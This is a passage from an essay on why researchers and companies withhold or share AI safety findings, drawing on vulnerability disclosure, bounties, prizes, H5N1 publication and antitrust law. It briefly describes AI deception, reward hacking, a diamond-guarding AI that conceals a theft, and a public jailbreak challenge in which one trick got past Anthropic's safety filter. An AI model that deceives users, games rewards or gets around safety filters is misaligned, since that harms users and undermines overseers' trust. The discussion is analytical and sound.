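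One obstacle to sharing data was that a rival could use it to work out how a company's software was designed, because the company chooses which events to record and how to label them according to what its software needs. Such a dataset is also expensive to assemble, and sharing it caused political trouble even between teams in the same company. The other obstacle was that the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something that belonged to the public. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes one who said "The data is the new gold," because whoever solves a safety problem first gets to market first.

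These results count against the simplest argument for sharing, which is that every company benefits when accidents are prevented. A bad crash damages trust in every self-driving car, just as a serious AI accident would damage trust in every AI company. The interviewees understood this common benefit, but their employers still withheld the data. Legal requirements had not helped much either. American companies had to report crashes, but the forms asked for little detail and the companies seldom volunteered more. Even the most complete public crash datasets left out basic facts such as the car's speed at impact.

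The study is small, and Sandhaus and colleagues found the interviewees through their own professional networks. Most interviewees worked with data and probably did not decide what to release. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A self-driving car company has to show that its cars are safe before it can sell rides, so safety knowledge is close to being its whole product. AI companies have been able to sell models they cannot show to be safe, so their safety findings may be worth less to them commercially and be easier to share. This could change if governments start to demand proof of safety before release.

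Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that self-driving car companies share dangerous situations, for example as road scenes in a common simulator, without sharing the software that handles them. An AI company could similarly publish a test that makes models deceive people and keep its training method private. Other developers would then know about the problem and could measure their progress, but each would have to find its own solution.

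### Shares in the employer

Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, so a researcher who publishes something that hurts the company also loses money. The loss is small for most papers. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million of shares, and publishing a safety method would reduce the company's value by 0.05% because rivals could use it. The researcher would lose $2,000, which is probably less than a good paper is worth to their career.

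The shares could even give the same researcher a financial reason to publish. Suppose rivals adopted the method and became less likely to cause an accident that would halve the company's share price. If this lowered the chance of such a fall by 1 percentage point, publishing would be worth $20,000 to the researcher.

Publishing a safety warning can cost a company's staff far more than publishing a safety method. If a warning delayed an important model and took 5% off the company's value, a researcher with $4 million of shares would lose $200,000, and an executive with $200 million of shares would lose $10 million. Executives usually have the final say on what the company publishes. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the incentives to hoard research will probably affect leadership, legal and communications teams much more than safety researchers.

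People whose shares would lose them a lot of money if a model were delayed may also need stronger evidence before they believe it is dangerous, and they may choose to study something else. This seems likely, but there is little evidence on whether it changes what safety researchers publish.

### When a warning reveals progress

A rival can also learn from a warning how far ahead a company is. Ding models this problem, including the rival's response.

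1. A laboratory finds solid evidence that its model has a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is advanced.
2. It learns how much a report would cost to prepare, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to C. It then publishes a warning or stays silent.
3. If it publishes, outsiders act to reduce the danger.
4. A rival sees the warning or the silence and decides whether to speed up its own research.

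The rival wants to speed up only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least u, because it would lose more business by being late against an advanced laboratory. Among laboratories with evidence, a share q are advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses K₁ and any other laboratory loses a smaller amount, K₂. Publishing is worth b, which includes any reward from outside.

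Suppose that q is 60%, u is 40%, K₁ is 2, K₂ is 1, C is 5 and b is 1.4. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would report whenever reporting cost less than 1.4, so 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones. That is above 40%, so the rival would want to speed up. But if the rival always sped up, an advanced laboratory that reported would gain 1.4 and lose 2, so it would never report. All warnings would then come from laboratories that weren't advanced, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

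The only stable outcome with any warnings lies in between. The rival speeds up just often enough to make 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, at which point it doesn't mind either way. When q is greater than u, the chance that it speeds up after a warning is

x = b / B, where B = K₁ + (1 − q) × u × (K₁ − K₂) / (q − u)

up to a maximum of 1. Here B is 2.8, so x is 1.4 / 2.8, or one half. An advanced laboratory reports if the cost is below 1.4 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.4, which happens 8% of the time. Any other laboratory reports if it is below 0.9, or 18% of the time.

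Now suppose a government or charity rewards laboratories for publishing warnings, which raises b to 2.1.

| | Reporting worth 1.4 | Reporting worth 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report their evidence | 8% | 12% |
| Other laboratories that report their evidence | 18% | 27% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Warnings per 100 laboratories with evidence | 12 | 18 |
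| Warnings that make the rival speed up, per 100 laboratories | 6 | 13.5 |
| Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 40% | 40% |

The reward produces 50% more warnings but more than twice as much racing. Someone who looked only at the warnings could easily miss the racing and would call the reward a success, because the warnings are just as accurate as before and the same proportion come from advanced laboratories.

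Whether the extra warnings make people safer depends on how much good a warning does and how much harm the racing does. In Ding's illustration, the response to a warning lowers the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up adds 4. A warning in the first column therefore lowers the risk by 1 point on average (3 − 0.5 × 4), and one in the second column doesn't lower it at all (3 − 0.75 × 4). The overall risk is lowest when reporting is worth 1.05, so a small reward could help, but a reward that raised that value to 2.1 would undo all the good that warnings do. Forcing every laboratory to publish would be worse still in this example, because 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would speed up every time.

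Adding a confidential channel works much better than public warnings alone. Suppose a private report to the people who can fix the problem is worth 1.2 to a laboratory, compared with 1.4 for a public warning, because it reaches fewer of those people. About 25% of laboratories then report publicly or privately, up from 12%, and the rival speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. If the rival sped up more often, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and a public warning would no longer be a sign of progress.

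This remedy suits a flaw in widely used software, which the software's makers can repair without telling a rival AI company. It doesn't suit a warning that a common training method makes models deceptive, because the rivals themselves need to act on that warning.

Ding's results also depend on the assumptions that a laboratory can't fake evidence of danger and that its warning reveals information about its research only indirectly. Real announcements often reveal more. Anthropic published test scores along with its warning about Claude Mythos Preview, so competitors could learn about the model directly. Ding also assumes that there are only two laboratories and that the rival chooses its pace only once. If there were many rivals with different costs, a larger reward would still lead to more warnings and more racing, but the share of warnings from advanced laboratories would rise slightly.

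The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large for that, a warning might persuade the rival to give up, and advanced laboratories would then have a reason to warn more often than others. So far, the leading AI companies have usually been close enough together that the model's assumption seems more realistic.

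## Rules for disclosing security flaws and hazardous research

Computer security researchers often find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone do what its maker meant to prevent, such as read other people's messages. These findings can be dangerous to publish and valuable to keep secret. The maker needs to know about a flaw to fix it, but a criminal could use the same knowledge to break in. Over more than thirty years, researchers and software makers have developed rules for who should hear about a flaw, when, and for what reward.

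### From full disclosure to fixed deadlines

In the early 1990s, when researchers reported a security flaw privately, the maker often did nothing. Some researchers turned to full disclosure, immediately publishing every detail on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993. This forced makers to act, but attackers learned of the flaw on the same day. Most of the industry now follows a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then tells the public once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

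The deadline affects how quickly makers fix flaws. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains that Google's researchers had let makers choose when flaws were disclosed for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team therefore gave makers 90 days before it would publish the details, fixed or not. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. One maker had become 40% faster at responding, and another had doubled how often it released security updates.

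Project Zero threatens to publish what it knows, whereas someone withholding a safety solution threatens to keep it secret. Makers have good reason to believe Project Zero's threat, because the team loses almost nothing by publishing. The team wants the flaw repaired and asks for no money. It also leaves itself little room to bargain. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists only five exceptions to its deadline in 12 years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, whose makers got 216 days.

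AI has weakened Project Zero's old argument that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helped attackers because turning a report into a working attack took so much skill. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that attackers using AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, and that several people are now more likely to find the same flaw. Since 13 November 2026, Project Zero has published every flaw after 90 days, fixed or not. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar reason for cutting the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027.

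The case for a shorter deadline is stronger when attackers are more likely to find flaws themselves, as an invented example shows. Suppose makers who meet a deadline do so on the last day, 5% of makers miss a 90-day deadline, and attackers learn of every flaw that becomes public unfixed. If attackers also have a 1% chance each month of finding a flaw themselves, they learn of about 8% of flaws before they are fixed. A 30-day deadline would then be better only if fewer than 7% of makers missed it. If the monthly chance is 10%, attackers learn of 31% of flaws before they are fixed under the 90-day deadline, and a 30-day deadline is better if fewer than 23% of makers miss it.

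Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline for fixes could backfire. They might fix the flaws it reported before worse ones that had no deadline, or stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. The team is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

### "No more free bugs"

Researchers have long been able to sell security flaws to buyers other than the product's maker. Some security companies buy flaws and pass them on to the maker. Governments and brokers also buy them, often for spying, and want them to stay unfixed. In 2019 the broker Zerodium publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a way into Android phones.

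In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), the researcher Charlie Miller described selling one flaw to a US government agency for $50,000 and losing the sale of another because the software's maker fixed it during the negotiations. The risk that someone else will find the same thing also weakens the position of anyone withholding an AI safety solution.

Most software makers paid researchers nothing for the flaws they reported. Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors* describes researchers who spent days or weeks looking for flaws and then gave them away. SC Magazine's *software bug researchers hunt green* recounts that two of Miller's colleagues held up a cardboard sign reading "NO MORE FREE BUGS" during one of his talks at the CanSecWest conference in March 2009. Miller had just won a contest there using a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that he had known about for around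 a year. When asked whether he had considered reporting it to Apple, he said that Apple pays its own staff to do the same job, so the work clearly has value. SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)* quotes this answer and a critic at the security company Sophos, who called Miller "breathtakingly cavalier about the safety of my data".

Miller (2009) suggested on a mailing list that the large makers pay into a fund for independent researchers. In another message, which Tinnes (2009) quotes, he said that he favoured responsible disclosure and that the public would gain if rewards led more people to look for flaws. Rutkowska (2009), another researcher on the list, saw no reason why makers would pay.

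The protest was fair as a refusal to work for nothing. Nobody owes Apple unpaid labour, and a researcher who stops looking for flaws has nothing to withhold. But Miller expected researchers to keep looking and stop reporting, and explained that makers would then suffer because attackers would exploit more flaws. This would have put pressure on makers by harming their customers, who had no part in the dispute. Someone who has a safety solution and waits for an offer before sharing it uses the same kind of pressure.

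Large software makers did start to pay people who found flaws. Google began offering these rewards, called bug bounties, for its browser in 2010, and Microsoft started a programme in 2013. It is hard to know how much the protest contributed, since makers also had to compete with the private market.

### When a bounty becomes extortion

In 2016 Uber paid $100,000 through its bug bounty programme to two men who had downloaded the records of about 57 million passengers and drivers. They had emailed Uber demanding a six-figure sum, although the programme normally paid no more than $10,000. Uber had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. It did not tell its customers or the US Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating an earlier breach.

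Uber's new management made the payment public in November 2017. The two hackers who received it pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to commit extortion. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, the company's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and concealing a felony.

The payment was not a genuine bounty, although it was called one. In a genuine programme, the maker sets the price and the rules before anyone finds a flaw. The finder does only what is needed to show that the flaw exists, and cannot punish the maker for refusing to pay. The two men had gone much further and held data they could release. Uber was also paying them not to tell the people whose data they had taken.

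If an AI company openly offers $1 million for a way to reduce deception, a researcher who provides one is collecting a bounty. A researcher who arrives uninvited with a finished method and a price has taken nothing from the company, so this isn't the kind of extortion Uber faced. But the company couldn't set the price before the researcher had leverage, and its users are still at risk while the two sides argue.

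### Betting against St. Jude Medical

Someone who finds a flaw can also make money from it without asking the maker for anything. In 2016 MedSec, a small security firm, concluded that heart devices made by the American company St. Jude Medical had serious security weaknesses. Instead of telling St. Jude, it took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices. Muddy Waters shorted St. Jude's shares, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, and published a report on 25 August. The shares fell by about 5% that day. MedSec received a fee and a share of any profit.

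MedSec argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have ignored a private warning. The report left out technical details that an attacker would need. St. Jude denied the claims and sued, and researchers at the University of Michigan questioned some of the evidence. But in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the devices' home monitors had vulnerabilities, and St. Jude released a fix. An update for about 465,000 pacemakers followed in August. The agency knew of no patients harmed by the flaws.

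This was the kind of speculation that Hirshleifer suggested for Eli Whitney, but based on a warning instead of an invention. MedSec stood to earn more if the news frightened investors more, and quietly fixing the flaws before publication would have removed most of the profit. Patients had to live with the news for months before a fix was available.

Someone who bet on a safety solution would have better incentives, because they would profit only if investors thought the method was good news. A person who found a flaw in an AI model could profit from warning about it, as with the St. Jude report, and would have the same temptation to exaggerate.

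### Medicine's rule against secret remedies

The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, in 1847, forbade doctors to dispense a "secret nostrum", a remedy whose owner kept its composition hidden. The reasoning, which came largely from the English physician Thomas Percival, was that hiding a remedy that works is "inconsistent with beneficence and professional liberality", while selling one that is valued only for its mystery shows "disgraceful ignorance, or fraudulent avarice".

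This argument is useful for alignment because it holds whether or not the remedy works. The holder of an unproven safety method could answer the rescue argument by saying that the method might save nobody. That doesn't answer the medical rule, because a holder who doubts the method shouldn't sell it as a secret.

The rule was easier on doctors than it would be on alignment researchers. A doctor who published a cure could still earn a living by treating patients, while an unpaid alignment researcher may have nothing else to sell. Medical societies could also expel members who broke the rule, and other doctors could refuse to work with them, but alignment research has no body comparable to a medical society.

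The 1847 code also forbade doctors to patent medicines and instruments, a tradition that made Banting reluctant to put his name on the insulin patent. The association later accepted patents, which at least make an invention public, but still condemned doctors who withhold new techniques from colleagues for personal gain.

### Who decided whether to publish the H5N1 studies

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to predict how flu behaves in people. The results were a warning that the virus might cause a human pandemic, but many people feared that the details could also help someone start one.

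The teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods. The next month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. In February 2012 a WHO meeting of experts, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

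The board gave several reasons for its reversal. The revised papers explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and new evidence suggested that the results could help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The board also saw no practical way to give the full methods only to people who needed them. Fouchier's team had used a virus from Indonesia, which had already fought over what it received in return for its virus samples, so keeping the results from Indonesian scientists would have been especially awkward.

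Nobody had clear authority over the decision. The board could only give advice, which the journals could ignore, and the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. This all happened after the experiments were over and quite a few people had seen the results. Still, the researchers did not decide alone whether their work was too dangerous to publish. People with different interests examined the full papers and gave reasons for their views, and a majority of the board agreed to change its recommendation. That process was much better than MIRI's or Conjecture's, though it would have worked better if the decision had been made before the experiments began.

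### Reporting flaws in AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for outsiders who find flaws in general-purpose AI models. It argues that AI has little of the infrastructure for reporting flaws that software security built up over decades. Many AI companies' terms of use forbid the kind of testing that reveals flaws, so a researcher who reports one risks losing access to the model or facing legal action.

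One set of proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems has three parts. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard form, stating which system they tested and how to reproduce the problem. AI companies would run disclosure programmes for a broad range of flaws, sometimes with bounties, and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerns.

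The coordination centre is the biggest change from ordinary software security, where a researcher usually reports a flaw to one maker. A flaw in one AI model often exists in others because companies train their models in similar ways. If a researcher reports it only to the company whose model they tested, that company may fix it while its rivals' users stay exposed. A shared flaw is somewhat like a safety solution, since many companies have to hear about either one before everyone is protected.

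### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to look for flaws in their own software, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). This applied coordinated disclosure to a tool for finding flaws. The partners got a head start on attackers, but also on every company Anthropic had not invited. Anthropic later widened access, and in October it replaced Glasswing and a related programme with three tiers of access, according to *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd).

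Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Repairs have lagged far behind, in what VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, called "a staggering failure". Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public figures for 2 November listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes in the previous eight weeks.

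VulnCheck's comparison is harsher than it should be, because the larger number counts candidates that a model generated. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 to the software's maintainers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that 629 of the disclosed flaws had confirmed fixes by 30 November. In VulnCheck's comparison, about 0.6% of all candidates had been fixed, but by the end of the month 12% of disclosed flaws had been. Cornelißen adds in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

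Even on the more favorable count, almost nine in ten of the disclosed flaws had no confirmed fix. Maintainers have limited time, and checking a report takes some of it even when the report is wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a later Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. AI agents that search for alignment methods could create the same problem for developers by producing promising methods faster than anyone can test them.

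Anthropic had also let its own deadline pass. Some serious flaws were still undisclosed more than 90 days after it reported them, and in November it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that those flaws had already remained undisclosed past a deadline three times as long as the new one. The extension may have protected users, but maintainers who see deadlines pass without consequence have less reason to hurry, which could make the new 30-day deadline less effective too.

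### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which cover newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

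Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two improved attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now.

There is a good case for withholding the methods. A weakness in the underlying mathematics can't simply be patched, so every organisation has to move to different algorithms, and an attacker could use a published method before they finish. The warning is still useful without the method because the replacement standards are already public. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

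Secrecy has also caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a confusing disclosure process in which missing information led to increasingly dire rumours. Organisations cannot tell whether the flaws break a widely used standard or only weaken the theory behind it, so they have more difficulty deciding how quickly to act. If two companies found these weaknesses separately within months, others may find them soon.

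The companies pass most of the earlier tests for honest precaution. They are not selling the methods, and they showed the findings to an outside party, the US government, and gave it a say over disclosure. But the government is not a neutral judge, because its National Security Agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The statement also gives no date or condition for releasing the methods. A promise to publish once most of the important systems have moved would fix that without helping attackers today.

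### Which rules suit an alignment solution

The rules of computer security were designed for findings that help attackers, and an alignment solution is usually a different kind of finding.

| Feature | Software flaw | Alignment solution |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act on it | Usually one maker | Every AI developer, each for its own models |
| Effect of telling one company | Can lead to a fix for all users of the product | Protects that company's users only |
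| Main harm from publishing | Attackers can use it until users update | Usually little, unless the finding is dual-use |
| Main harm from silence | The flaw stays open, and someone else may find it | Other developers release models without the protection |
| Whom a deadline should press | The maker who has to fix it | The holder who has not published |
| How to check it | Reproduce the problem | Test it on current models, with no sure test for later ones |

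Telling one company first makes little sense for most AI safety solutions. A private report gives a software maker time to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. An alignment method has no such maker, and telling one AI company privately mostly gives that company a lead. Exceptions include a monitor that would work less well if models learned its details. Its holder could tell all the major developers privately and publish a general description.

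Disclosure deadlines can also work for AI safety solutions if they bind whoever holds the solution. A researcher or company that wants time to finish a paper, file a patent or look for a buyer could announce a publication date and keep to it regardless of any offers. This limits the harm from delay. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay would mean 0.3 percentage points less risk reduction. Committing to a date would also make it impossible to threaten permanent silence, which is a good reason to adopt the rule but also why someone who hopes to bargain would refuse it.

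Bug bounties are only partly a model for rewarding safety solutions. An AI company can set a price in advance for a method that passes a stated test, but writing that test is much harder than checking whether a browser flaw exists. Prizes for solutions have the same problem. The company should also not be able to buy the finder's silence. A bounty for a flaw can reasonably require a short period of secrecy while the maker repairs it, but the same condition on a safety solution would keep it from everyone else who needs it.

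The rule against secret remedies transfers best to AI safety research, provided it has an exception for dangerous findings. The H5N1 dispute suggests that people who do not profit from the secret should read the whole finding and say which parts, if any, should stay private. Alignment researchers have no professional body to enforce such a rule, but journals, funders and employers could each adopt it for the work they publish or pay for.

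Some research uncovers both a flaw and a solution. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain kind of request makes one company's model deceive its users, and also finds a training method that reduces deception in many models. The researcher should report the request privately to that company, check whether other models respond the same way, and set a deadline. They can usually publish the training method at once, without the examples that would show people how to trigger the flaw.

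## Rewards, agreements and laws meant to bring findings into the open

A researcher who commits to a publication date gives up bargaining power and often any chance of payment. A sponsor who wants to pay them still faces the disclosure paradox, in which the sponsor doesn't want to pay before seeing the finding and the researcher doesn't want to share it before being paid. Prizes, grants, payment after use and escrow each avoid this problem in a different way.

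The sponsor of a prize commits the money in advance and names a judge. The researcher can then reveal the method without relying on the sponsor's good will, and the sponsor pays nothing for a method that fails. Both sides depend on the judge and on the wording of the test, as John Harrison learned in his dispute with the Board of Longitude over the longitude prize. The rules should also require publication, or the sponsor could become the method's only owner.

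A grant pays for research before the researcher has a finding to withhold. The funder judges the researcher's record and plan, and can require publication as a condition of funding. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million, offering up to £1 million per project. Funders also pay for failures. If each project costs £500,000 and one in twenty succeeds, each success costs £10 million, although the nineteen failures can still produce useful negative results. Grants do little for an outsider with no record, or for someone who already has a finished method.

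Paying researchers when others adopt their methods lets them publish first and still earn money. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price manufacturers received for each dose of pneumococcal vaccine they supplied to poor countries. A fund for alignment could pay the inventor of a published method $2 million a year for each large developer that used it, for up to five years. If five developers used the method for all five years, the inventor would earn $50 million.

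The fund would not have to value the idea in advance, and adoption is some evidence of quality because developers have to spend engineers' time and computing power on it. But developers mostly adopt what improves this year's products, so the fund would probably pay too little for protection against rare disasters. It would also have to divide the money when one model uses several methods, and an inventor in debt might not be able to wait for payment.

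Escrow suits someone who has a finished method and doesn't trust the buyers. It could work like this:

1. A donor or a group of companies deposits the money with a third party, and the researcher deposits a sealed copy of the method.
2. Both sides agree on an examiner, the tests and the pass mark.
3. The examiner applies the method to a model the researcher has never used, and keeps some of the tests secret.
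4. If the method passes, the third party pays the researcher and publishes the method on the same day.

Publishing the method on the day of payment keeps it from ending up with a single buyer. A government institute that already tests companies' unreleased models could examine the method. The tests would cover only current models, so the third party might pay 40% at once and the rest over three years if the method kept working on newer models.

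Grants are probably the best way to fund most alignment research, since nobody can yet write a good test for a complete solution. Escrow would be more useful for the rare outsider who already has something that works.

### What alignment prizes have bought

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano launched the AI Alignment Prize, which offered $5,000 for publicly posted work on alignment. They received more than 40 entries in two months and were impressed enough to triple the total to $15,000, divided among six winners. The fourth round, in the second half of 2018, offered $20,000 but attracted ten entries. The organisers then ended the prize because participation had fallen from round to round.

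The first prize went to a classification of the ways a measure stops being useful once people try to maximise it. The classification was valuable, but it was not a method anybody could test. The judges were rewarding good work, so they never had to decide whether somebody had solved alignment.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, set a more specific problem in its contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that people monitor through a camera. A thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera, and the AI knows it. Developers want to train the AI to tell them. But rewarding answers that look right to people would reward both an AI that reports what it knows and one that merely predicts what people will believe, because the two give the same answers whenever people are right.

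The center offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that would reliably produce the honest AI. The judges tried to defeat each strategy by describing a case in which it would produce the other AI. In January and February 2022 they received 197 proposals. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Nobody won $50,000, but the contest was good value for getting ideas into the open, because the organisers paid for partial progress and published the main approaches along with the counterexamples that showed where they failed. The judges could not settle how much those counterexamples mattered in practice. A strategy might work on every real system despite failing in one imagined case, or might fail for a reason the judges didn't think of even if they found no counterexample.

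The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began in 2022, offered money for warning signs, namely tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could check entries by running models of several sizes. They had set aside $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, but awarded only eleven third prizes of $5,000 each. Google researchers then tried the eleven winning tasks on larger models. Performance kept getting worse on only four and recovered on six. The judges had measured the effect correctly, but it often didn't hold for larger models. A prize for an alignment method would carry the same risk, because a method could work on the models tested and fail on larger ones.

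More recent contests have mostly rewarded people for finding flaws. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for undiscovered flaws, including deception and reward hacking, in gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download. Flaws are easier to judge because judges can reproduce them.

### A $100 million prize for a solution nobody can refute

Some people have proposed a far larger prize of $100 million for an alignment solution that experts cannot refute. It might attract brilliant mathematicians and physicists who have never worked on the problem. The sponsor would pay only if somebody won. The prize is also small compared with the possible benefit, since lowering the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 percentage point is worth $10 billion.

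Critics expect the prize to attract confident wrong answers. Suppose it draws 500 entries, there is a 20% chance that one of them is right, and experts refute 99% of the wrong ones. On average, about five wrong entries would survive, compared with 0.2 right ones, so only about 4% of the survivors would be right. If the experts refuted 99.9% of wrong entries, the figure would rise to about 29%. Cutting wrong entries to 50, for instance by charging a deposit that serious entrants get back, would help just as much. But AI agents can now write plausible entries very cheaply, so a real contest might attract far more than 500.

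Entrants would also learn to make their work hard to refute, even when it is wrong. Experts have more trouble finding errors in a vague or enormously complicated proposal. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, a wrong answer that relies on it could pass every review.

Anthropic's tests of a safety filter show that experts' failure to find a flaw can be weak evidence that there is none. The filter was meant to stop Claude from answering dangerous questions, for example about chemical weapons. In a private test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single trick that would get past it on all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a single trick that worked on every level, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The two versions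 differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but having more attackers with fresh ideas helped.

A huge prize could also encourage secrecy. As in the earlier two-stage example, a prize that pays $100 million for the whole solution and nothing for the first half gives anyone who finds the first half a strong reason to hide it.

Three changes would make the proposal much better. The sponsor could reserve perhaps a third of the money for earlier published work that the winner used. It could pay well for refutations, which would give capable people a reason to look for flaws in the entries. And it could hold back most of the money for several years while developers test the winning method on new models. Even then, no company should treat winning the prize as permission to release a dangerous model. I expect the prize would do some good with these changes, mostly by paying for partial results and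 refutations.

### Why antitrust law may deter companies

Companies could share many safety findings without being offered a prize, but their lawyers may advise against it because of antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

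Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of a legal case can deter companies from useful safety work. The paper's examples include joint testing, reporting accidents to one another, and exchanging alignment methods, which would save companies from repeating the same research. Anthropic asked in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits.

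The deterrent can be large even if a company would probably win in court. A successful private plaintiff can usually collect three times the actual damages. If a company sees a 1% chance of losing a case over $500 million in actual damages, its expected cost is $15 million before legal fees.

American regulators used to give clearer advice on collaboration between competitors. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had guidelines with "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm, but withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests restoring and updating them. Companies can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance, but this takes more work and draws the regulator's attention.

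The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection for joint research and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only actual damages, which would cut the $15 million in the example to $5 million. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it does not protect a joint pause in AI development. Felstead considers such a pause a hard case because it could look like competitors agreeing to produce less.

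Under antitrust law, exchanging a safety method is much less suspicious than agreeing to a pause, provided the companies don't also exchange prices or product plans. A company that publishes a method makes no agreement with anyone, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for leaving an ordinary safety method unpublished. It better explains why companies don't privately share unreleased models, or details of a monitor that would work less well if everybody knew them.

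### What rivals have shared so far

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, but that o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most of Anthropic's alignment tests. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models refused far fewer but made more mistakes.

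Each company learned about weaknesses from a rival with no reason to flatter it, and published the results. But the companies shared tests and warnings, not training methods. They also tested only released models, which Felstead thinks may reflect fear of regulators. The cooperation had commercial limits too. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of use, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

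The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a more permanent arrangement. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and Felstead notes that very few details are public.

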